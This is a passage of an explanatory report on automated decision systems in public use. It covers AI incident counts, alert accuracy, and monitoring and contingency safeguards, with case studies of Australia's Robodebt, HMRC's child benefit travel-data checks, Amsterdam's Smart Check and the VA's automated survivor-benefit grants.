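# Automated decision systems already in use: how they fail, and the safeguards and contingency plans that contain the failures

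## Terms, and what incident counts can show

An automated decision system is software that makes or shapes a decision about a person, a vehicle or a transaction. Welfare agencies use it to work out who owes them money, hospitals to pick out patients who may be getting worse, police forces to identify people in camera footage, trading firms to send orders to an exchange, and taxi companies to drive their cars. Some of these systems are machine-learning models trained on past data. Others are fixed rules written by people, sometimes just a formula.

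All automated decision systems make mistakes, as did the people who did the work before. The important questions are how often a system errs, how long the errors continue before anyone notices, and whether anyone decided beforehand who would switch it off and what would do the job instead. Yearly counts of "AI incidents", the most commonly cited figures, provide little information about any of these.

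### The terms, on one example

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a near miss from February 2026. A sepsis alert, reportedly generated by AI, almost led to a dialysis patient receiving intravenous fluid that may have been the wrong treatment, but a clinician stepped in. Clinicians commonly treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by giving a lot of fluid quickly, but a dialysis patient's kidneys cannot remove that fluid.

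A *failure* is an output or action that is wrong by the standard of the task, whether or not it harms anyone. An *incident* is a failure or misuse that caused harm or nearly did, and that somebody recorded. The dialysis case qualifies as a near miss. If a hospital's sepsis alert does not flag a septic patient whom a nurse is already treating, that is a failure but not an incident, and nobody outside the ward will count it.

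The alert's *operating domain* is the setting, population and conditions in which staff use it, which may differ from those its developers had in mind. Accuracy can also decline after installation through *drift*, a change in the data or the world. For example, a laboratory may start reporting a blood test in different units, or a new infection may fill the wards with patients unlike those in the training data. A *silent failure* occurs when more of the alerts are wrong but they still arrive on time and look the same as before. Detecting one requires *monitoring*, the measurement of a system's behaviour and effects after it has gone into use.

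### Four kinds of failure

A *wrong rule* is a mistaken instruction that the software follows exactly as written. If the hospital's protocol orders the same dose of fluid per kilogram after every alert, with no exception for dialysis, every dialysis patient who triggers the alert gets the wrong order until someone corrects the rule.

A *wrong prediction* comes from a system that estimates. The sepsis model gives each patient a score, and its developers can make wrong scores less frequent but cannot eliminate them.

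*Use outside the design conditions* can cause a sound system to fail. A model trained on adults in emergency departments may do badly if an administrator extends it to the maternity ward, where a fast pulse often has another cause.

Finally, people can *misuse a correct output*. The dialysis patient may well have had sepsis. If so, the alert was correct, and the trouble began when someone took "possible sepsis" to mean "start fluids".

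The distinction matters because each kind of failure needs a different repair. Retraining the model will not fix a bad protocol, nor will improving the protocol help if the model is running on the wrong ward. A short incident record often has too little detail to identify the kind of failure. Classifying the dialysis case would require knowing whether the patient was septic, what the alert told staff to do, and whether the developers' data included people on dialysis.

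### How many alerts are right

For systems that predict, the person receiving the alerts mostly wants to know the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on three quantities. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone. The *base rate* is how common the thing is among the cases the system examines. Then:

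PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the fraction of all patients who have sepsis and set off the alert. The denominator adds the fraction who set it off without having sepsis. Correct alerts outnumber false ones only if sensitivity × base rate is larger than (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate). For a rare condition, the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) therefore has to be lower than roughly the base rate, which is hard for most real classifiers to achieve.

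A vendor can therefore quote accurate sensitivity and specificity figures without telling the buyer what share of alerts will be right, because that share also depends on the base rate in the buyer's own wards. A low PPV may be acceptable if checking an alert takes a minute and missing a case can kill, but not if each alert ends in an arrest or a demand for money.

### Safeguards, by when they act

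A *safeguard* is anything that prevents, detects, stops or repairs a failure. For example, before a hospital uses a model, it can test the model on records of its own past patients and decide which wards may use it.

While a system is in use, the organization using it can monitor it and arrange *human oversight*, meaning a person with the authority and the information to check, override or stop the system. A nurse who may ignore an alert but cannot see which readings triggered it has the authority but not the information. Oversight can also be weakened by *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which researchers have studied directly in experiments. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, defines oversight more broadly to include the ability of affected people to appeal a decision and obtain redress.

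When the system fails, the hospital needs to stop it and keep caring for patients. A *kill switch* stops the alerts at once. A *rollback* restores an earlier version of the software, which helps if a new release caused the fault but not if the patients have changed. The *fallback* is the method, often manual, that keeps the service going in the meantime. Here, nurses score vital signs on a chart. Stanford HAI illustrates safety with an industrial control system that switches to manual control when anomalies pass a threshold. This works only if someone on shift still knows how to run the plant by hand.

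The hospital then repairs the harm by going back through the charts, telling the patients, correcting what staff still can, and paying compensation for the rest. A *contingency plan* sets out in advance who stops a failing system, what replaces it, whom to tell and how to repair the harm. It should be based on an *impact tolerance*, the greatest disruption to a service that its operator has decided beforehand it can accept. The hospital might decide that it can do without automated alerts for a night but not for a month.

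### How the two main counts come about

According to Stanford HAI, the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, about 55 per cent more than the 233 in 2024. The yearly number had stayed below 100 until 2022.

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020 as a public repository of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a case, and people are asked to do so when they are unsure whether it counts. Human editors then decide. The credits page lists 902 new incidents for the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, and 93 for the next named contributor, so the total must depend to some degree on how one person spends his time. Counts for past years also keep changing as the editors add older incidents. Between May and July 2026, for example, they added a wrongful arrest in Maryland dated June 2021.

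The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, casts a wider net. Its monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, a peak, with a six-month average of 326. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out how the figure arises:

1. A news platform called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes the events that carry AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
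2. A small language model throws out events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models repeat the exercise on the individual articles, and the event takes whichever label most of its articles received.
4. Another model compares each new entry with similar existing ones and merges those that seem to be the same story.

The OECD defines an incident as an event involving actual harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. It defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

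The OECD's method is likely to count an article published more than four days after an event as a separate event. The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries since, so comparisons across that date need care. Its methodology page gives the daily number of incidents and hazards as around 10 in one place and 30 in another. The OECD also warns there that it does not verify the press reports and that they probably cover only a subset of what happens.

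In mid-September 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 17,629 incidents and hazards of very different kinds. Recent hazards included a speech by China's minister of state security, an appeal from the UN's human-rights chief, and two entries for what looks like one announcement by AI executives about slowing down. The monitor listed Iowa's decision on how to spend settlement money from Meta as an incident.

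### Why the counts cannot settle the matter

Both tallies rest largely on press reports. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes an anonymous workshop participant who called incidents "so dependent on news coverage". Silent failures are the least likely to reach the press, at least until someone notices them. Stanford HAI adds that the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and conspicuous cases.

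Its editors have been trying to correct that lean, and their corrections change the numbers. The database gained 109 records between February and April 2026 and 148 in the following three months. At least fifteen of the 148 concern Kosovo. Atherton explained in August that reports about an election there had prompted him to work backwards through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

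A more basic problem is that neither tally records how many decisions the systems made, so neither can give a failure rate. The OECD's monitor does track incidents as a share of all AI news, and that share has fallen. This measures news coverage rather than decisions, and the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) describes its trends as trends in coverage. A survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey measured the share of organisations reporting any AI incident, which was 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, while the database's count rose by half. Among the organisations that did report incidents, however, the share with three to five of them rose from 30 to 50 per cent. Legal duties to report incidents may in time produce better data.

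Incident counts also don't measure scale, because each incident counts once regardless of its size. In the batch that ended in July, one record covers an earthquake-warning system that reportedly failed to send urgent alerts to millions of people. Another covers a scam in which someone used a generated picture of a missing dog to get a vet's fee from its owners. A welfare formula that sends out wrong demands for years could also be recorded as a single incident.

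Most records in the databases describe something other than a decision system failing. MIT publishes a classification of every record in the AI Incident Database, made by a language-model pipeline. Systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents. The share of incidents that people caused on purpose rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and fraud and targeted manipulation also grew. The share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell over the same years. This doesn't show that deployed systems became more reliable, because the number of such incidents can rise while their share falls, and MIT calls the patterns indicative only.

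Atherton's grouping of the 148 records gives a rough idea of how much remains. Eight concern public-sector power and automated institutional decisions, five concern employment, pricing and profiling, and 18 concern robots, vehicles and other systems in the physical world. Together these make up about a fifth of the records, and even they include a report of a humanoid robot kicking a boy at a demonstration.

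The rise from 233 to 362 could reflect worse systems, wider use of the same systems, more thorough searching, or more fraud. The databases are valuable for finding cases, but they are poor evidence on whether automated decisions are getting safer.

### What operators could measure for themselves

Better figures would have to come from the organisations that run the systems. In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a study by Rao and colleagues, AI 800-4, that sorts monitoring after deployment into six categories. The last column of the table below applies these categories to the sepsis alert.

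| Category | What it measures | On the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Are the alerts as accurate as they were at installation? |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Do alerts reach every ward without delay? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency | Do nurses understand the alerts, and what do they do next? |
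| Security | Openness to attack and misuse | Could someone tamper with the readings? |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Does the hospital use the model within its approvals? |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide downstream effects | Is the alert changing how a whole region uses antibiotics? |

A silent failure occurs when a system still passes its operational checks but has lost its functionality. An operator who tracks only uptime will miss it.

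Several of the practical obstacles also concern functionality. Rao and colleagues report that organisations lack agreed baselines and thresholds for deciding when to act on a deviation, that drift is difficult to detect, and that the correct answers needed for checking are often late, expensive or unobtainable. With the sepsis alert, for example, it may be impossible to tell whether the alert was right once a clinician has treated the patient. Other participants raised questions closer to contingency planning. One found it unclear what the plan was once monitoring had found an anomaly, and another asked who could act on a finding.

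These are practitioners' views, not measurements of how well anyone monitors. Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation drafted the categories from 23 papers, with some help from three language models. They then held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium, and expanded their reading to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme, working from notes because nobody recorded the sessions. The study concentrates on generative AI, although the staff consider the concepts relevant to other kinds of machine learning. It covers fixed rules only briefly, though a formula can also fail silently.

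### The questions to put to each case

Individual systems sometimes leave a much better trail than the counts do, in audits, court judgments and regulators' files. To compare a benefits formula with a robotaxi, one has to ask the same things of both:

- What does the system do, and is it a learned model or a set of fixed rules?
- How did it fail, and out of how many decisions?
- How long did the fault run, and who found it?
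- What stopped it?
- What took over while it was off?
- How does it compare with the people or the method it replaced?

Data are most often missing for the last question, because few organisations measured the error rate of their clerks or doctors before they bought the software. Without that baseline, even a precise failure rate for the system can't show whether switching it off would make anyone better off.

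## Robodebt, UK child benefit checks and Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Australia's Robodebt scheme is one of the best-documented failures of an automated decision system, because a royal commission and a federal court have both examined the records. The scheme used no machine learning. Officials used a formula to estimate benefit recipients' earnings that was wrong for a large class of people, and the government kept using it for more than four years.

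### How the formula produced a debt

Australian law ties social security payments to what the recipient earns in each fortnight, while tax records typically give a total for a year or a spell of employment. The Federal Court of Australia, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), sets out how the Department of Human Services combined the two:

1. The department obtained a person's income from the tax office and spread it evenly over the period it covered. A full year's income became 26 equal fortnightly amounts.
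2. It compared those amounts with the income the person had reported while on benefit.
3. Where the comparison pointed to an overpayment, it told the person to explain the discrepancy.
4. If the person did not supply enough information, it decided that he or she owed a debt. It then collected the money by docking later benefits, taking tax refunds or drawing on bank accounts.

Suppose someone earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit, truthfully reporting no income. Suppose also, for illustration, that a recipient can earn A$150 a fortnight freely and then loses 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. The calculation runs:

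Averaged income = (13 × A$1,000) ÷ 26 = A$500 a fortnight

Apparent overpayment = 0.5 × (A$500 − A$150) = A$175 a fortnight

Apparent debt = 13 × A$175 = A$2,275

This person received the right benefit and owes nothing. Averaging creates the debt by moving half of the wages into months when the person had none.

Averaging causes no error when earnings are steady all year. When earnings vary, it can miss a real overpayment. Under the same illustrative test, someone who is on benefit all year and earns A$1,000 every other fortnight should lose A$425 in each of those 13 fortnights, or A$5,525 in total. Averaging gives 26 reductions of A$175, or A$4,550. People who had worked for part of the year and claimed benefit for the rest, as commonly happens after losing a job, were most at risk of being charged debts they did not owe.

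The department could still have used the average to pick out cases for review, but it treated an unexplained discrepancy as a debt. This reversed the burden of proof. A creditor normally has to show that money is owed, but here recipients had to disprove the debt, which in practice meant producing fortnight-by-fortnight evidence about old jobs. People who had thrown away their payslips, or were too ill to answer, were treated the same as people who had cheated.

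### The warnings, and the years before it stopped

According to the Federal Court, the Australian government asserted at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful Robodebt debts against approximately 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

These figures count debts that had no legal basis, but some of the people affected had been overpaid. The later settlement has a category for people whose debt, when properly recalculated, was at least as much as the government had taken. So even after a royal commission and a class action, there is no clear error rate for Robodebt.

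Before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014 that averaging might not fit a law requiring actual fortnightly income, according to passages of the Royal Commission's report quoted by the court. Policy staff added that a debt calculated this way might be wrong. An internal minute to two ministers in February 2015 said the change would need legislation, but by early March the proposal going to Cabinet said it would not. Its drafters did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The wider budget package included projected savings of A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure.

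The warnings continued after the letters went out. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then heard challenges to benefit decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging as the basis for a debt. The Federal Court considered that the lack of a legal basis had certainly become clear by 2017. The government kept raising debts solely on averaged income until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop. Lawyers filed a class action the same month.

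Robodebt therefore failed visibly. Recipients could see something was wrong as soon as they opened the letter, and the tribunal explained what it was. But a successful appeal resolved only one person's debt, and the department kept applying the formula to everyone else. Nobody with the power to stop the scheme treated the rulings as a reason to do so. A better appeals process would have helped individuals, but it would not have ended the use of the formula unless the department had been required to suspend the method after losing an appeal over it.

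### Refunds, compensation and the law since

In November 2020 the government agreed to repay the A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline by The Conversation. The Human Rights Law Centre notes in *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* that the A$112 million included legal costs. The government also reduced to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly through averaging. Prime Minister Scott Morrison had apologised in June 2020, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) by APRA, the Australian financial regulator. He had signed off the idea five years earlier as social services minister.

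The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. It found that Robodebt had been "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted it in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The documents supported a new and more serious claim of misfeasance in public office, which alleged that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. No court tried that claim, because the government settled. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced A$475 million in compensation in September 2025 and said it would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history if the court approved it.

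The court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. Including legal and administrative costs, the government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier sums. People from whom it recovered money can take a fixed A$1,750 without providing evidence. Others can take A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them loss, and anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment. Another category covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. The administrators expect to finish the individual payments by the end of July 2028, nearly nine years after the scheme stopped.

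Repayments, interest, compensation and costs add up to about A$1.4 billion, against the A$1.7 billion that the original package was supposed to save.

Services Australia, the agency that now runs these payments, records that the government accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. Parliament also passed the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024, which from 10 December 2026 will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when software makes, or substantially contributes to, decisions that significantly affect people. Disclosure would probably have done little about Robodebt, because the scheme was already publicly known and already broke the law.

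### The UK reads travel records as emigration

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose the right to it, but HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so payments can continue for years after the family has left. In *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, reconstructed HMRC's attempt to tackle this problem.

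HMRC gave claimants' details to the Home Office, which matched them against travel records and told HMRC which claimants seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more. The matching used a fixed rule, not a learned model. The records came mainly from information that airlines collect before departure, so a passenger who cancelled at the last minute could appear to have left. They covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry, or through Dublin and across the Irish land border, could appear never to have returned. The Home Office had told HMRC that the data could be grounds for an enquiry but not proof of where anyone lived.

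In its pilot, from March to December 2024, HMRC took this advice fairly seriously. Experienced staff first searched the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) payroll records for signs that the person was still working in the UK. This allowed HMRC to clear 527 of the 4,183 matches it investigated without contacting the families. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 and asked them to prove their residence. It found 61 per cent of them ineligible, compared with about 50 per cent in its other Child Benefit enquiries.

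Three things then changed before the rollout of August 2025:

- HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not yet available, and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them.
- Anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area got a 14-page form with 73 questions, up from 14 questions in the pilot. HMRC had not tested it.
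- The Home Office searched five years of travel, where the pilot had covered 12 months. HMRC hadn't planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun. One effect was that it sometimes queried a parent's absence from before the child was born.

Operational, analytical and policy staff agreed the first two changes at a workshop in May 2025. HMRC had not made any one senior official responsible for the project, and nobody carried out a formal risk assessment of dropping the payroll check. The cross-government board that had approved the data sharing did not hear about the changes before giving its final approval, and its rules did not require HMRC to mention them.

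As in the pilot, HMRC stopped the payments when it opened the enquiry. The family then had a month to send return tickets, a school letter, bank statements and a summary from their doctor. If they did not reply, HMRC ended the benefit.

HMRC told the auditors that it had used no automated decision-making, because staff had carried out each suspension. That is true in a narrow sense. The temporary staff had the authority to override a travel match, but without the payroll check they had almost none of the information they needed to do so. Claimants could not yet have offered an explanation, because HMRC first wrote to them when it suspended their payments.

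### Who noticed, and what HMRC did

HMRC tracked how many ineligible claims it found and how much money it saved, but had no direct measure of how claimants were faring. Weekly calls did point to a problem, rising from 8 per cent of active enquiries in late September to 19 per cent in early November. Total complaints about Child Benefit did not change, so they would not have revealed it.

At the same time, The Detail, an investigative news site, reported on families from Northern Ireland who had flown out of Belfast and returned through Dublin. With the *Guardian*, it then found the same problem across Britain. Its article *'Deeply troubling'* includes one parent who had missed her flight because she was in intensive care and another who had planned to attend a wedding in Norway that never took place. A single parent in East Yorkshire, who had no passport, received a letter about her supposed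 move to Spain. She thought it was a scam and ignored it until her payments stopped.

The National Audit Office credits HMRC with making changes within two to four weeks of the problems emerging. Although HMRC became aware in mid-October that it had to act, it opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, the most of any week in the NAO's figures. It stopped opening new enquiries at the end of the month, by which time it had suspended 23,794 claims.

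HMRC then trained the new staff to do a simpler payroll check, which by mid-November had restored 5,327 payments without the families having to prove anything. Others could confirm their eligibility by telephone. HMRC apologised, backdated the payments and offered compensation under its existing policy, although by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200, to 51 people. It can't say how long families waited for their money on average, because it didn't keep the data.

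### How many parents were entitled

The most widely quoted figure is that 17,048 of the 23,794 parents were entitled to child benefit all along. *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (PublicTechnology, 2026) reports that HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, gave MPs this figure as the number of payments restored by the end of December. Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson told Parliament in January that HMRC had found 1,109 claimants non-compliant and had 5,637 enquiries open (*Child Benefit*, 2026). Subtracting both from 23,794 leaves 17,048.

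HMRC has since found recording errors in its early data and concluded that it had understated how many ineligible claims it was catching, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote, *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). Marks (2026) gave the Treasury Committee revised monthly totals in a letter of 2 September.

| Position at | Entitled, as first reported | Entitled, as corrected | Ineligible, as corrected | Still open, as corrected |
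|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 |
| End of November 2025 | 14,994 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| End of December 2025 | 17,048 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 27 July 2026 | – | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

About 61 per cent of the closed cases therefore concerned people who were entitled to the money, down from the 71 per cent that HMRC announced in January. The Public Accounts Committee, another committee of MPs, still uses the earlier figure, given as "over 70%", on the page for its inquiry, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*.

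The winter figures would have misled people even if the records had been perfect. Parents who were still in the UK had a strong reason to call immediately, so HMRC closed their cases first. The number found ineligible rose from 1,000 in December to 9,600 in February.

The final split between eligible and ineligible claimants is still less certain than it looks. Marks told MPs in January that the people in the open cases had not replied to HMRC and that it deemed them to have left the country. Many of the 9,300 ineligible findings are therefore probably based on a failure to reply, and the East Yorkshire parent's case shows how weak that evidence can be. In the pilot, claimants overturned around 14 per cent of the ineligible findings on appeal, according to The Detail in *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. The National Audit Office also thinks that confirmation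 by telephone probably made the check easier to pass, so some of the 14,400 found eligible may not have been entitled.

The share of the travel match's flags that were correct (its positive predictive value) seems to have fallen from 54 per cent in the pilot to 38 per cent in the rollout as of April 2026. Moving the payroll check cannot explain this by itself, because the auditors counted the people it cleared in both periods. HMRC attributes the drop to the telephone route. The accidental five-year search may also have contributed. Moving the check certainly meant that 5,327 families lost their payments and had them restored later.

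In Northern Ireland the match was usually wrong. Of the 826 people HMRC investigated there, 744 were entitled. An HMRC director quoted by PublicTechnology said the pilot had probably covered only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. I doubt this fully explains the failure. At a 90 per cent error rate, 140 cases would contain about 126 mistakes, which a simple tally by region should have exposed unless the payroll check had already removed most of them. Northern Ireland also accounts for little of the national total, and excluding it raises the ineligible share only from about 39 to 40 per cent.

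The rollout was less accurate at finding ineligible claims than HMRC's other Child Benefit enquiries, which had a hit rate of about half. It still identified thousands of overpaid claims. HMRC estimated that it saved £60 million, but had expected £128 million in the first year.

### Amsterdam tests a model and stops

Amsterdam started with a more sophisticated tool and a more cautious plan. In June 2025, Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published a joint investigation of Smart Check, a machine-learning model the city had built to screen welfare applications. The model scored each application but did not reject anyone by itself. Staff investigated applications with high scores more closely.

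The developers trained Smart Check on the results of the city's past investigations. They left out characteristics such as nationality and gender, and chose a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so that staff could see what had raised a score. Leaving out nationality doesn't prevent a model from treating nationalities differently, because other inputs can stand in for it. The city therefore compared error rates across groups and found that the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often. The developers corrected this by changing the weight of cases in the training data.

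The corrected model looked much fairer on paper. But when the city tried it on real applications in 2023, it was biased in a different way, now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. The pilot also did not show the gain in accuracy that was supposed to justify the project. The city ended the pilot, and caseworkers went on screening applications as they had before.

Suppose a model catches 60 per cent of the applications with a real problem and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the sound ones, in every group. In a group where 20 per cent of applications have a problem, 43 per cent of the model's flags will be right, but in a group where 10 per cent do, only 25 per cent will be. Part of the difficulty is therefore that the developer has to choose between equal error rates and equally reliable flags. Later changes in who applies can also undo whatever balance the developer achieved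 on old data.

### Is a pilot enough?

Amsterdam's safeguard arguably worked. The city decided in advance what it would measure, tested the model under real conditions, found a fault that had not shown up in the historical data, and stopped before using the model on everyone.

Opponents of the project, including the city's own advisory council of welfare recipients and their advocates, thought it should not have got that far. They objected to treating people who ask for help as suspects. A more technical objection is that records of past investigations reflect where investigators chose to look, so a model trained on them learns old suspicions along with actual wrongdoing. A live pilot also tests the model on real applicants, who can't easily refuse when they need the money.

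I find the objection persuasive against this model, which had no demonstrated benefit to weigh against those drawbacks. It is weaker as a general objection to learned models, because caseworkers would still have to choose which applications to examine, and their choices can be skewed too, usually without anyone measuring the skew. A ban on learned models also would not have affected Robodebt or the child benefit checks, since neither used one.

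Pilots are not always enough, though, because Robodebt and the child benefit checks had them too. Services Australia dates Robodebt's pilot to early 2015, but no trial of debt collection could have fixed a method whose legal basis the government's own lawyers already doubted. HMRC's pilot suspended payments to 1,411 families who turned out to be entitled, 39 per cent of those it wrote to. HMRC still regarded the pilot as a success and as support for suspending payments immediately, because its aim had been to find out whether the data would catch ineligible claims, and they did. Amsterdam treated wrongly flagging people as possible grounds for ending the project.

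HMRC then rolled out a different process from the one it had piloted. The first seven weeks, at a few hundred enquiries a week, could have served as a second trial, but HMRC scaled up in mid-September without measuring how many suspensions were wrongful.

The March 2026 relaunch was closer to a proper pilot. HMRC started with 50 new enquiries a week and had a separate team check how staff handled every case. It restored the payroll check at the start, added sea and rail records, and excluded people in Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. Payments now continue for at least a month while the family responds. This matters more than any improvement in the matching, because a wrongly matched family no longer loses money if it replies in time.

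By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650, finding the claimant ineligible in nearly half of the closed cases. It has since returned the checks to normal operation. HMRC now expects to save less than it first forecast, and proposes to recover some of the difference by searching travel records over a longer period. A similar change went unnoticed in the 2025 rollout. This time HMRC plans to exclude absences that ended before the family's claim began.

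## Automated survivor benefits and AI review in Medicare

Robodebt and the UK child benefit checks used automation to find payments to recover or stop. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses it to approve payments. When a veteran dies of an illness or injury connected with military service, the surviving spouse, children or parents may qualify for a monthly benefit called Dependency and Indemnity Compensation. The VA now grants thousands of these claims a year without a staff member looking at them.

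In January 2026, Medicare, the federal health insurer for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, began a riskier experiment in which private companies use AI to help decide whether it will cover certain treatments. The companies earn money when they refuse coverage.

### How the VA grants a claim without staff

The department's independent inspector general examined the survivor claims in VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026). The process, which the VA began phasing in around 2020, works as follows:

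1. Software extracts data from scanned documents such as the application and the death certificate.
2. It applies fixed rules, written by the VA's pension staff, to decide whether the family qualifies.
3. If the claim meets every rule, the software grants the benefit, authorises the payment and produces a decision and a letter.
4. If the claim fails a rule at any stage, it goes to staff, who gather evidence and decide it by hand.

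The software can therefore grant a claim but cannot refuse one. This limit is sensible because a family whose papers the software can't process waits longer but doesn't lose the benefit. But it also makes mistakes harder to notice. Unlike the people who got Robodebt letters, a family that receives money it isn't entitled to may never find out, and has little reason to complain if it does, so the VA has to look for these errors itself.

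### Why "98 per cent wrong" is a misreading

VA OIG reviewed grants from September 2023 to August 2024. It drew two random samples of 80 from 8,488 automated decisions, one from the 1,003 cases in which high blood pressure caused or contributed to the death, and one from the rest. It sampled the blood-pressure cases more heavily because early tests had suggested they contained more mistakes, then weighted the results to represent all the decisions. It estimated that about 8,119 of the decisions were within the review's scope.

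| Problem | Cases in the sample of 160 | Estimated decisions, out of 8,119 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision did not list the evidence properly | 160 | 8,119 |
| Decision lacked the long explanation then required | 159 | 8,107 |
| Letter omitted findings in the family's favour | 145 | 7,166 |
| Internal summary sheet was in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 |
| Payment was wrong | 9 | 418 |

VA OIG reported that, allowing for sampling error, at least 8,000 decisions or letters, roughly 98 per cent, had a legal or procedural deficiency. But the available evidence supported most of the grants. In a typical faulty decision, the software listed the death certificate as the only evidence and left out other documents, such as those showing that the claimant had been married to the veteran.

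Of these omissions, the missing favourable findings are more serious than the order of an internal summary sheet, which few families will ever care about. A finding that the death was connected with military service binds later decision-makers unless it was clearly mistaken, so a widow who deals with the VA again years later could be worse off without it in writing.

The widely quoted figure for wrong payments, "at least 2 percent", is a cautious lower limit. VA OIG's central estimate was 418 decisions, or about 5 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 124 to 713. Because the estimate was based on only nine cases, VA OIG published a lower limit of 189 instead. It likewise published a figure of at least $2.7 million for the money involved, although its central estimate was $6.7 million. Both amounts include underpayments. In some cases the software had granted a benefit for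 a death unrelated to military service, and in others it had left out extra money for a surviving spouse who needed a carer.

VA OIG did not check a matching sample of claims that staff had decided by hand, so its review cannot show whether the software made more mistakes than staff did. At least one defect was common to both, since pension officials said that staff often used the short explanation too.

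### A weaker check on the automated claims

An analyst at the VA reported the incomplete evidence lists in April 2020. According to VA OIG, the pension service closed the report the same month without changing anything, because it thought the decision and the letter together listed enough to satisfy the law. VA OIG found similar errors in 20 more decisions from September and October 2025, so the fault had lasted more than five years.

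The VA's routine quality checks were unlikely to detect the problem again. For claims that staff decide, reviewers use a checklist covering the evidence, reasoning and legal content of the decision. Their checklist for automated claims mainly covered whether the software had read the data correctly, followed its rules and been right to grant the benefit. It did not include checking whether the letter contained the favourable findings that the law requires. A reviewer could therefore pass a claim because the software had followed its rules, even if those rules were deficient.

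The VA replied that the two checklists should never be identical, since the one for manual claims is meant to catch variation between people. This is a reasonable argument for checking fewer automated decisions, because software that applies a bad rule makes the same mistake every time, but it doesn't justify leaving legal requirements off the automated checklist. A reviewer who compared even a handful of letters with the law would probably have found the problem, which appeared in nine out of ten.

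Congress also lacked a clear account of the system. The PACT Act of 2022, a law on veterans' benefits, required the VA to submit a plan for modernising its technology and to describe how it would incorporate certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". The VA sent the plan in 2023 and a supplement in 2024, but did not disclose in either that it was already granting some survivor claims with no human involvement.

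The VA's lawyers had advised in August 2022 that these principles were aspirational and would not prevent the department from paying some survivor benefits automatically. They may well have been right, since the Act says "should" throughout. But even if they were, the VA still had to describe how it would incorporate the principles. Members of Congress hadn't heard about the exception, so they could not judge it.

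### The VA's objections, and what has changed

The VA only partly accepted VA OIG's first recommendation, which was to make automated decisions comply fully with the law and VA procedures. It maintained that the decisions already met all legal requirements and that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings. Its pension staff had earlier agreed with VA OIG about the errors it identified.

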